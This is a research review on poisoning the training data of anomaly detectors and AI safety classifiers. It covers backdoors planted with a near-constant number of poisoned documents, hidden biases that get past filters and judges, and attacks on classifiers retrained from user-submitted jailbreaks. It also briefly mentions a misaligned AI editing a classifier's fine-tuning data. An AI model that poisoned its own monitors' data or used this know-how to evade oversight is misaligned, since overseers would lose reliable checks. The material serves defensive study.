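Only one of the four attacks in the test traffic had been planted, but the detector missed more than 60% of all attack packets. All four attacks target the same software, so they may share byte sequences. The false alarm rate hardly changed, so an operator would have had no warning.

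The planted packets were probably a tiny part of the traffic. If each of the 100 slices on www1 held one copy, they made up 100 of roughly 2.3 million packets, or about 0.004%. A defender who assumed that attacks make up less than 1% of the data would have been right, and the vote would still have failed. The vote can also fail without an adversary, for example if an infected machine on the internet probes the server every few hours.

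### Help from other sites

An attack that saturates one site's data may be rare at another. Cretu and colleagues therefore proposed that sites share their models of abnormal traffic, which each site has already built from the packets its own vote dropped. Models of normal traffic would be of little use to other sites, because normal traffic differs from site to site.

They tried two ways of using another site's abnormal model:

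- **Direct differencing** deletes from the local detector every byte sequence that also appears in the other site's abnormal model.
- **Indirect differencing** goes back to the training packets. It drops any packet that the local detector accepts but another site's abnormal model recognises, then trains the detector again on the rest.

Cretu and colleagues poisoned one host at a time with each of the four attacks and let that host use the abnormal models of the other two. On average, the poisoned detectors caught 45% of attacks on www1, 52% on www and 48% on lists. Both methods restored detection to 100% on all three hosts but had different side effects.

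| Host | False alarm rate, poisoned | False alarm rate, direct | False alarm rate, indirect | Byte sequences lost, direct | Byte sequences lost, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.10% | 64,777 | 231 |
| www | 0.27% | 0.71% | 0.26% | 44,180 | 201 |
| lists | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.10% | 6,655 | 179 |

Direct differencing removes far too much, because a byte sequence that is odd at one site may be ordinary at another. Indirect differencing removes a sequence only if it occurs in no packet that passes the check. This takes 11 to 33 minutes per host instead of 14 to 26 seconds, and it requires the site to have kept its packets.

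The method assumes that the adversary cannot poison every site at once. Cretu and colleagues argue that this would take a lot of resources, since the adversary would have to identify all the collaborators and attack them over the same period. That seems reasonable for a large group, but the method also needs at least one other site to have received the attack and caught it, as both of the other hosts had in the tests. Sharing therefore helps most against attacks that hit many sites unevenly. It helps least against a patient adversary who writes an attack for one company and uses it nowhere else, because no other site's abnormal model will contain that attack.

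A dishonest collaborator could also list ordinary traffic as abnormal, causing false alarms elsewhere. Cretu and colleagues leave this problem to future work but suggest reputation systems as one possible solution.

### Contaminated logs from a water plant

In their study of industrial detectors, Ozbek and colleagues measured reach as a percentage of the clean training data. They contaminated that data in three ways: adding randomly chosen attack records, adding the attack records closest to the average of the normal data, and adding noise to some of the normal records. In each case, the number of records added or altered equalled 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of clean records. Most of the detectors had about 277,000 clean records, so 1% was nearly 2,800.

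The table gives each detector's results on clean data and its lowest F1 score under any of the twelve conditions.

| Detector | Basis of the score | F1, clean data | Miss rate, clean data | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of 30-step sequences | 0.88 | 20% | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Crowding compared with 20 neighbours | 0.88 | 14% | 0.22 |
| Angle-based detection | Angles to 10 neighbours | 0.87 | 20% | 0.20 |
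| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of single records | 0.87 | 20% | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.85 | 23% | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM | Boundary around the normal records | 0.81 | 29% | 0.75 |
| PCA | Main directions of variation | 0.81 | 31% | 0.77 |
| Histograms | Frequency of each measurement's values | 0.77 | 34% | 0.76 |
| Clusters | Distance from eight clusters | 0.75 | 39% | 0.57 |
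| Isolation forest | Number of random splits | 0.73 | 42% | 0.73 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Distance from a trimmed centre | 0.73 | 32% | 0.60 |

The five detectors that did best on clean data lost the most. Four of them lost at least half of their F1 score when random attack records made up just 1% of the pool, while the plain autoencoder declined gradually. An operator who suspects even slight contamination would do better with PCA than with local outlier factor, despite PCA's lower score on clean data. The isolation forest's F1 score did not fall, but it missed 42% of attacks even without contamination.

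The minimum covariance determinant, a robust statistic, ignores the most distant records when it estimates the centre and spread of the data. It still lost more than ordinary PCA did, so using a robust statistic does not guarantee that a monitor will withstand even 10% contamination.

Random attack records generally did more harm at low rates than those closest to the normal average, probably because they covered a wider range of attacks. The noise had little effect, although Ozbek and colleagues tried only one strength. No adversary had optimised the contamination against a particular detector, so the true worst case could be lower than the values in the last column.

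Because the clean pool was always the same size, these results cannot separate the effect of the share from that of the number of records. The detectors' designs suggest that both can matter. A nearest-neighbour detector that measures the distance to the fifth-nearest training record will accept an attack once its training data contains five very similar ones, however many normal records there are. By contrast, the simple server detector, which uses a mean and standard deviation, accepted the attack after 82 copies among 1,000 normal records and would need about ten times as many among 10,000.

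### A fixed number of documents

The best evidence for large language models concerns backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Models of every size learnt to produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase when the training data contained 250 poisoned documents, but none did so reliably with 100.

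Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The results were broadly similar, even though the smallest model's share was more than 20 times as large. Training the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount of clean text also made little difference.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues varied the number of clean records from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of poisoned records still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned records in fine-tuning datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 records.

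Even a small share of poisoned data is therefore a risk to a developer who collects data from the public. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate enough of Wikipedia to poison about 0.27% of a common training corpus. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, that share would contain more than 1,600 times as much text as the 250 documents.

Filtering is also hard when a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack. Suppose 100 poisoned documents are harmless if they get past the filter, as 100 were in these experiments. The filter then has to catch 60% of the poisoned documents if the adversary adds 250, 90% if it adds 1,000 and 99% if it adds 10,000. Adding more clean data would not lower these percentages.

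Harder behaviours may need more than the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more complex behaviour that had to survive several later stages of clean training. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked on 20% of test prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the 250, it worked on 1.4%. This comparison rests on a single training run at each level, and the corpus stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data fell together.

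Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, likewise says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

These experiments trained general language models, not monitors. The fine-tuning results are probably the closest guide to safety classifiers, since developers often build those by fine-tuning a language model. *Rapid Poison* (2026) provides some direct evidence that poisoning a small share of the data can seriously harm such a classifier. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier missed 73% of harmful queries that contained a trigger.

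### When the share matters

Other kinds of poisoning do weaken as clean data is added. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested poison that gives a chatbot a hidden liking for a chosen subject. They found that 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

Poisoning that makes a model worse in general also seems to follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law,

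damage ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so the share does not settle the matter alone.

The exponent a determines how much a defender gains by reducing the adversary's share of the training data. Cutting the share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth if a is 2, but only to a tenth if a is 0.5. Halder and colleagues proved that a would normally be 2 if the training loss changed smoothly with the share, but the exponents they measured were not whole numbers.

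Their explanation concerns rare, extreme records. In a simplified regression model, training limits the influence of each record, as the tolerant methods do. A higher limit lets the model learn more from the rare records but also gives each poisoned record more influence. Suppose the share of clean records larger than t falls as t^(−q). With the best limit, damage scales as the poisoned share raised to the power q / (q + 2) if the number of features grows in proportion to the number of records, and 2 − 2/q if records are plentiful compared with features. For q = 4, these exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth reduces the damage by a factor of about 22 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Halder and colleagues present the link from this model to real language models as a hypothesis.

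The same share of poison does more harm to some datasets than to others. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tested the strongest known attacks, with 3% poison, on linear classifiers that had no defence. The error rose by less than four percentage points on two pairs of handwritten digits, by about nine on photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 on a set of spam emails. When they removed the borderline emails, which made the clean task easier, poisoning still raised the error by more than 30 points. A low error on clean data therefore doesn't prove that a classifier will resist poisoning. Their analysis found that classes resist poisoning when they lie far apart and vary little, and when the limits on a valid record leave the adversary little room.

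Backdoors and general damage probably differ because clean data do more to correct general damage. Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so adding more of it does little to change what the model has learnt about the trigger. General damage affects inputs that clean records also cover, so each clean record helps to undo it. By the same reasoning, if an attack resembles nothing in normal traffic, an anomaly detector may need only a fixed number of poisoned records to learn to treat it as normal, whereas the number needed to shift an average grows with the size of the dataset.

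### How many voters 250 records require

The voting certificate assumes that each poisoned record can flip one voter's vote. To withstand 250 such records, a defender needs at least 501 voters that all agree before any votes are flipped, because with 500, the vote could tie. Each of the 501 voters trains on about 1/500 of the data.

Voters rarely all agree. If 80% choose the right answer and the rest choose the other one, the margin is 60% of the voters, so a margin of 501 takes 835 voters. Each voter then has even less data, which is likely to reduce the share that choose the right answer to below 80%.

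Whether this is practical depends on how the number of records the adversary can poison grows with the dataset. In general, withstanding k poisoned records takes 2k + 1 unanimous voters. The table compares an adversary who adds 250 records with one who always controls 0.1% of the data.

| Training records | Voters needed against 250 records | Records per voter | Voters needed against 0.1% | Records per voter |
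|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 501 | 100 | 101 | 495 |
| 500,000 | 501 | 998 | 1,001 | 500 |
| 5,000,000 | 501 | 9,980 | 10,001 | 500 |

Collecting more data gives each voter more to learn from if the number of poisoned records is fixed. If the poisoned share is fixed instead, more data only adds voters, each with about 500 records, or about 50 if 1% of the data is poisoned. So the result of Souly and colleagues is bad news for ordinary training but better news for a defender who uses voting. The benefit disappears if the new data come from sources the adversary can also reach.

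Suya and colleagues describe a more general version of this limit, the lethal dose conjecture. It holds that the number of poisoned records a learner can tolerate is roughly proportional to N / n, where N is the size of the dataset and n is the number of clean records that the most efficient learner needs to get a given case right. The ratio can be explained by voting. A dataset of N records can train N / n voting models on n records each, and the adversary has to corrupt about half of them. Suya and colleagues add that n is usually unknown, and that the conjecture can be too pessimistic about attacks that only add records to cause general damage.

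Levine and Feizi's image tests give an idea of n. Fifty images per voter were enough for handwritten digits, but 200 were too few for photographs of objects. Splitting those photographs among 501 voters would leave each with only 100.

A safety classifier might have more training data per voter. Splitting the 1.9 million raw samples collected for DT-Guard among 501 voters would give each about 3,800. That could be enough to fine-tune a language model to detect common kinds of harm, but if a jailbreak had only 1,000 examples, each voter would get about two.

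### What a defender has to measure

A defender can start by counting how many records each user account, contractor, customer or machine supplied, and how many time slices those records fall in. The largest contributors give a rough idea of how much one adversary could add, although an adversary may control several accounts. A source present in most of the time slices could defeat a vote across them, even if it supplied very few records.

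Whether the number or the share matters for a particular monitor is a question for an experiment on trusted data. The defender can plant harmless stand-ins for an attack, labelled normal or safe, and train the monitor on three sets:

1. 100 planted records in 100,000.
2. 100 planted records in 200,000.
3. 200 planted records in 200,000.

If the monitor misses the planted attack equally often after training on the first and second sets, and more often after the third, the number of poisoned examples matters. If the miss rate is the same for the first and third sets and lower for the second, the poisoned share of the training data matters. If all three rates are the same, the amounts of poison were too small or too large to show which matters. The test inputs must include the planted attack. The experiment needs several kinds of stand-in attack, because the result for a simple trigger may not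 hold for a more complex behaviour.

Voting also requires an estimate of n. The defender can get one by training single voters on smaller and smaller samples and noting the size at which each kind of attack starts to go undetected. The rarest attack that the monitor must catch determines the minimum sample size. If voters need 2,000 records to recognise it, a dataset of 500,000 supports 250 voters. Even if they all agree, the vote can withstand at most 124 poisoned records before a tie becomes possible.

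## Whether harmful records can be recognised

A defender who knows how much poison a monitor can tolerate still has to find the poison to remove it. Filtering and misuse removal both assume that harmful records look different from harmless ones. Published results differ on how often this is true.

### Poison that simple filters catch

The harmful records in many published poisoning attacks are easy to spot. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tried existing attacks against five common filters, and none got past them. The designers of many of these attacks had not considered that the defender might filter the data.

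Draganov and colleagues report similar results for language models. Before testing their own hidden poison, they tried two kinds of filter on known poisons. One flags records with words that are unusually frequent compared with a reference dataset. The other is a judge, a language model that checks the records for suspicious content. In some tests they gave the filters no information about the attack, and in others they tuned the filters to the attack or described it to them.

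| Poison | Information about the attack | Caught by word frequency | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a nonsense trigger word | None | 100% | 100% |
| Records that give a model the persona of Hitler | Full | 100% | 100% |
| Records about Israeli dishes | Full | 0% | 100% |
| Two sets of answers in a secret code | Full, with the codebook | Not tested | 100% |

The judge flagged at most 6% of the other records in these tests, and some of those were objectionable for other reasons. The third row shows that a filter can miss every poisoned record even when another filter finds them all. The good result in the last row depends on having the codebook, which a real defender rarely would.

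### Five filters and a spam detector

Koh and colleagues then tested an adaptive adversary against five filters: the sphere and slab filters, a nearest-neighbour test, a training-loss test and a test that flags records outside the main directions of variation. They trained a linear classifier after each filter had dropped the most suspicious 5% of each class. There were 3 poisoned records for every 100 clean ones. The table shows the classifier's error with whichever filter worked best.

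| Task | Error on clean data | Error with poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 3% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Little change |

The spam detector is itself a monitor. The adversary added only about 124 emails to its clean training set of 4,137. The filters removed about 213 emails, enough to have included all the poisoned ones, but many of those removed were evidently clean.

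Harmful records are hard to recognise because the defender fits the filter to data that already contain the poison. For example, if the poison has changed the model used in the training-loss test, the poisoned records fit that model well and some clean records do not.

The sphere and slab filters are harder to distort in this way, since 3% of the data can hardly move the centre of a class. But they describe normal records so coarsely that harmful ones can fit within their limits. A defender therefore has to choose between filters that a few poisoned records can distort and coarser filters that accept a wider range of poisoned records.

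The test was demanding because the adversary knew the clean data, the test data and the training method. The results may not carry over to neural networks, since the classifiers were linear. The classifiers used only word counts, and no person inspected the emails. A person could have noticed a poisoned record if its word counts didn't correspond to any grammatical sentence.

The defender also did better when the adversary had wrong information. When Koh and colleagues changed the training algorithm or the loss function without adjusting the poison, the training-loss test prevented much of the damage, but the other filters did not. Keeping the details of training secret may help a little. Stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its data, did not help by itself. It generally raised the error with the sphere filter, because the model had more trouble fitting both the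 clean records and the poison.

### What a perfect filter would still let through

Koh and colleagues doubt that a better model of normal records would be enough to identify harmful ones, because records that are each plausible can still distort the data as a group.

In the server example, the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 10 and the threshold is 130. About 7% of normal values are 115 or higher, so no filter could reasonably reject a record for having the value 115. But adding 100 records with that value to the original 1,000 raises the threshold to about 133. The filter keeps the damage small but cannot prevent it without also dropping normal records.

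Poisoned records can do much more damage when the data has many features. With one feature, most normal records lie within about one standard deviation of the centre. The spam data has 5,116 features, each a word count, and if these were independent, a typical record would lie about √5,116, or 72, standard deviations away. A filter that removes records far from the centre has to keep normal records at that distance, so it also keeps poisoned records there.

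However, an unrecognised record need not do much harm. If training could find the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training data, each of the 124 poisoned emails could cause at most one extra mistake on a clean email. A classifier with more than 124 extra mistakes on clean emails would make more mistakes in total than the one training would have chosen without the poison. The error on the clean training emails would therefore rise by at most 124 / 4,137, or three percentage points. In the experiment, the test error rose by 21 points.

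Ordinary training minimises a loss that can grow without limit, not the number of mistakes, so one badly fitted record may outweigh many others. Koh and colleagues suggest a bounded loss as a possible remedy, but warn that it makes training harder and could let an adversary steer training towards a poor solution.

### A judge that knew how the attack worked

*Phantom Transfer* provides a harder test of whether defenders can recognise bad records. Its poison gives a chatbot a hidden liking for a chosen subject, but the poisoned records are everyday questions with short answers that do not openly mention that subject. Draganov and colleagues tested eleven defences against it, including a control that removed a random 10% of the records.

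The two kinds of filter that had caught the known poisons now caught between 0.1% and 5.8% of the records. These rates are weak evidence of detection because, without any information about the attack, the word filter also flagged 3.6% of clean records and the judge flagged 7.8%. The judge did hardly better when it was given the subject, the attack method and the model that had written the records. It caught a few records with traces of the subject, such as a shopping list in the pro-British data that included "bin liners", the British term for trash bags.

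Four other filters, including spectral signatures and an isolation forest, looked for unusual records in a numerical representation of the text. In another defence, a language model paraphrased every answer. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on examples of the actual poison for all four subjects. A real defender would not have these examples.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the chosen subject as its favourite after training on the defended data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

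| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, tuned to the attack | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a robust version of spectral filtering | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
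| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Each figure rests on about 50 questions, so differences of ten points or so may be due to chance. The classifier stopped the poison for Stalin but not for the other three subjects. It was weak, choosing the correct category out of five only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So even with labelled examples, it found little in a single record to show whether it was poisoned.

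Paraphrasing seems to have helped more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call its effect marginal. Averaged over the four subjects, it cut the rate from 60% to about 33% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 57% to 39% for the larger GPT-4.1. It did not remove the effect of the poisoned data, and for the United Kingdom the smaller model's rate went up.

In another experiment, Draganov and colleagues used records that expressed the liking openly. These affected the trained models less than the hidden kind did, which puzzled the researchers. The result suggests that the records most likely to worry a reader are not always the most harmful.

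### How far these results reach

Unless stated otherwise, every record in these test datasets was poisoned. This probably put filters such as spectral signatures at a disadvantage, because they look for an unusual minority within a clean majority. Dropping records also could not lower the poisoned share, because every remaining record was poisoned. A defender with mostly clean data would be better placed, particularly because the effect of this poison depends on its share of the data.

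In one experiment with mixed data, Draganov and colleagues built a backdoor version from 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean records, and neither paraphrasing nor the judge given details of the attack prevented it. The word filter would be of little use on such a mixture because it removes poisoned records only slightly more often than clean ones. If it dropped 5.1% of the poisoned records (its rate on the pro-British data) and 3.6% of the clean ones, the poisoned share would fall only from 50% to 49.6%.

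Draganov and colleagues thought the records looked harmless, but did not formally test whether human reviewers could find a pattern in them. They trained general assistants, so applying the results to monitors is an inference. A safety classifier built from a language model might pick up a hidden bias in the same way, such as trusting a certain kind of text. But it is usually trained to give only a verdict on each record, so it has less to imitate than a model trained on full written answers. In their experiments, the poison had a much weaker effect when the questions left less room for different answers.

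The most direct evidence about monitors still comes from the spam detector, where filters for harmful records failed against an adversary who knew how the detector was trained.

### Signs outside the text

A record that looks normal may still have an unusual effect on training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) looked for such effects in image classifiers. Of 500 poisoned images, only about 8% were responsible for the attack's success when the classifier was trained from scratch, compared with about 90% when only the last layer of an existing network was trained.

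Dropping the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence missed many of the harmful ones and removed many clean ones. But the harmful images had unusual gradients, which describe how each image would change the model. After a few passes through the data, their gradients were unlike one another and unlike those of the rest of their class. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped the images in each class by gradient during training and dropped any image that was alone in its group.

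This greatly reduced the success of several published attacks, with only a slight loss of accuracy and no need for trusted data. However, it relies on a limit to how far the adversary can alter each image, which does not apply to an adversary who writes whole records. A rare legitimate record might also end up alone.

Gradients may also help reveal hidden leanings in text. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from apparently unrelated data written by another model. They expect ordinary checks of the data to miss the signal. But when they induced the trait by adjusting the internal activity of the model that wrote the data, the gradients of that data correlated with the adjustment, which they consider promising for auditing. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026),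 however, concludes that data attribution, which estimates how much each training record contributes to a model's behaviour, does not reliably filter out records that transmit traits this way.

A hidden trait may be detectable in a whole dataset even when it is not detectable in single records. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) introduces SALVE, a method that searches for a readable prompt that would explain the data. For example, if a model wrote the records after being instructed to love owls, the search should return a prompt about owls. SALVE reliably identified the hidden trait in the standard setting and also worked when the data included unrelated records.

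This would warn a defender about a problem with a data source but would not identify which records to drop, so the defender might have to discard the whole source. A warning also would not prove that the data are harmful, since SALVE sometimes found a trait that training on the data did not pass on.

The defender can also examine the trained model. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had another language model judge the answers. The judge flagged ordinary poisoned models in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%. Petri, an automated tool that holds longer conversations with a model, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Prompts that made the model continue a given opening, such as a declaration of loyalty, gave mixed results.

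Asking the model directly and giving it an opening to continue both worked much less well on models with a backdoor. A safety classifier that returns only a score cannot answer questions about its preferences, so the closest equivalent is to test it on trusted examples of attacks.

### Rewriting every record

A defender who cannot tell which records are harmful can change them all. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite the entire training set before fine-tuning. For each record, the system finds the three most similar examples in a collection of harmless text and gives them to the model with an instruction to remove any malicious intent.

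The method was tested on four language models and five backdoors, with 400 poisoned records in a training set of 800. Without a defence, the models complied with prompts containing the trigger 74.6% of the time on average. Rewriting reduced this to 30.7%, plain paraphrasing to 41.0%, and the best of the methods that acted during or after training to 49.0%.

In a second test, 2% of 5,000 records were openly harmful and had no trigger. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model complied with.

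| Model | Before poisoning | Poisoned | After paraphrasing | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 58.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 33.4% |

Paraphrasing did not help the two Llama models, presumably because it kept the harmful meaning. Rewriting helped all four models, but the Llama models still complied far more often than before the poisoning. In one timed test, the total time for rewriting, training and answering rose by 38.5%. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks did not fall.

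Halloran and Bhatt also prove that adding the harmless examples makes a harmless result more likely, assuming that such examples are more probable in a harmless context than in a malicious one. The proof does not show how large the increase is.

These results seem to contradict those of *Phantom Transfer*, but the threat models differ. Halloran and Bhatt's poison is openly harmful content, in most tests with a fixed trigger phrase. A rewriting model can recognise and remove the harmful content, and new wording may break up the phrase. The records that carry the hidden liking in *Phantom Transfer* contain nothing harmful to remove, and the liking survives many changes of wording. Halloran and Bhatt did not test an adversary who knew about the rewriting.

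Plain paraphrasing weakened the poison by fairly similar amounts in both studies. It cut the success of Halloran and Bhatt's backdoors by about 45%, and that of the hidden liking by roughly 30% to 45%, depending on the model.

The rewriting model can also poison the data. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, instructed a model to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Training on the paraphrases raised another model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even when the paraphrases had been strictly checked for changes in meaning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reproduced the effect with a different filtering process. A defender should therefore use a rewriting model they trust at least as much as the data.

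Rewriting training records is poorly suited to monitors. An anomaly detector has to learn the exact packets or sensor readings that occur in normal operation, so altered records would defeat its purpose. A safety classifier needs harmful text as its unsafe examples. If the rewriting model turned a jailbreak labelled unsafe into a harmless question, the label would be wrong and the classifier would learn to raise false alarms.

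A developer could use a model to rewrite only the records labelled safe. A jailbreak mislabelled as safe would then become a harmless question, which would make its label correct. But the safe records would share the rewriting model's style, and the classifier might learn to recognise that style instead of harmlessness. Paraphrasing the unsafe records with the same model, without changing their meaning, would reduce this risk.

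### Which poison filtering has stopped

Filtering has worked against accidental contamination that looks different from normal records, and against poison with a visible mark, such as openly harmful text or a fixed trigger word. Spectral filtering has removed backdoors from image data when the poisoned images were a small minority and shared a feature. In most of these tests, nobody had designed the bad records to pass the filter.

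Poisoned records designed to evade standard filters have got past them in text datasets, but they did little damage in two image datasets whose classes are easy to separate. No filter has reliably stopped a hidden bias spread across ordinary-looking records, even when the defender had full knowledge of the attack.

Harmful records can be easier to recognise in a safety classifier's training data than in a chatbot's, because a jailbreak labelled safe still contains a harmful request. A careful judge may find that request if it reads the text without relying on the existing label.

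## Safety classifiers retrained on attacks collected from users

People who write jailbreaks keep changing them, so developers have to keep retraining safety classifiers. The quickest source of new examples is the jailbreaks that users send, but some of those users are adversaries who can choose what the classifiers learn from. Developers have tried both keeping most user text out of training and relying on it.

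### Training from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version of Anthropic's classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They built the training data in five steps:

1. People write a constitution, a list of permitted and forbidden topics. One version permits explaining school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes harmless and harmful questions and answers on each topic.
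3. Further rewriting varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or putting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A model that has read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques writes new attacks.
5. The developers add a pool of harmless text and fine-tune the classifiers on the whole set.

The harmless examples came from contractors rather than production traffic, so a user cannot get a jailbreak into them just by sending it to Claude.

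In automated tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. According to Anthropic, 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts to break the system in a public challenge in February 2025. The system held for five days, then four participants got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question. Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the challenge, as it could in normal operation.

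For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues changed the classifiers to evaluate each answer together with its question, because some jailbreaks produce answers that look harmless on their own. The first stage of the final system is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The table compares the final system with two intermediate designs and a rebuilt version of the original. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

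| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Refusals in production | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Cost clearly fell, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the rebuilt version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks, so chance could explain much of the difference. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* cites an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the original study's 0.38%. Measured from the rebuilt version, the drop is about 32%.

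Some outside text may still enter these classifiers' training data. For one test, Cunningham and colleagues used only attacks by testers whose exchanges had never served as training data, which implies that other testers' exchanges had. They also suggest that data more like production traffic could improve the classifiers. Such data would give users a way to influence training.

### Training from fresh jailbreaks

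In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and try to block each new strategy after seeing one or a few examples. The developer finds a successful jailbreak by checking the chatbot's answers afterwards. A language model then summarises the strategy and writes similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, making up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The developer fine-tunes the classifier on these variants and harmless prompts, and resets its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

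The test covered six jailbreak strategies and three chatbots. After the classifier was trained on variants of one example per strategy, new attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often. Attacks using altered versions of the strategies, which the classifier had not seen, succeeded 93.6% less often.

Most of the benefit came from the number of variants. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the researchers repeated the original examples, compared with 1.3% when they used all the variants. The quality of the model that wrote the variants mattered less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%.

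Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. But the test prompts came from WildChat, which also supplied the harmless training examples, so refusals might rise more on other traffic.

Peng and colleagues note that the method is poorly suited to cases where a single harmful answer could do great damage, because an attack has to succeed before the developer can respond. They also warn that adversaries who know how the system adapts may design attacks around it.

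### Poison among the examples

*Rapid Poison* (June 2026) found that when a safety classifier is retrained on attacks collected from users, poisoning 1% of the training data could make it miss up to 96% of harmful queries or flag every harmless prompt of a chosen kind. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a constitutional classifier, whether it trained on about 8,000 examples or 33,000.

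The second result extends to safety classifiers what Souly and colleagues found for general language models, that an attack needs a nearly constant number of poisoned records regardless of the size of the training set. This implies that generating variants of submitted jailbreaks is riskier, because turning each one into ten training records keeps the adversary's share of the data the same but multiplies the number of poisoned records by ten.

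The adversary in *Rapid Poison* is a user who can submit jailbreaks but cannot change the harmless examples or the labels. Bowers and colleagues instead consider an insider, or a misaligned AI, that can edit the training data directly. Generating the data from rules prevents most users from influencing it, but not the insider, so Bowers and colleagues recommend that companies restrict access to the fine-tuning data. They also mention exhaustive automated review and checks within version control as defences, but tested neither.

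### Screening and a hardened generator

*Rapid Poison* tested two defences against poisoned submissions. The first was a language model that screened each jailbreak before it reached the generator. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. For the two kinds of poison that were hardest to detect, it missed 24.1% and 18.5%. Poisoned jailbreaks are hard to tell from clean ones because clean ones are also written to manipulate a model.

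Suppose users submit 1,000 jailbreaks, of which 50 are poisoned. Screening at these average rates would remove about 36 clean examples and 45 poisoned ones, leaving five poisoned examples. If the adversary sent 500 poisoned examples instead, about 50 would remain. Limiting how many examples the developer accepts from each account would therefore help, although an adversary may have many accounts.

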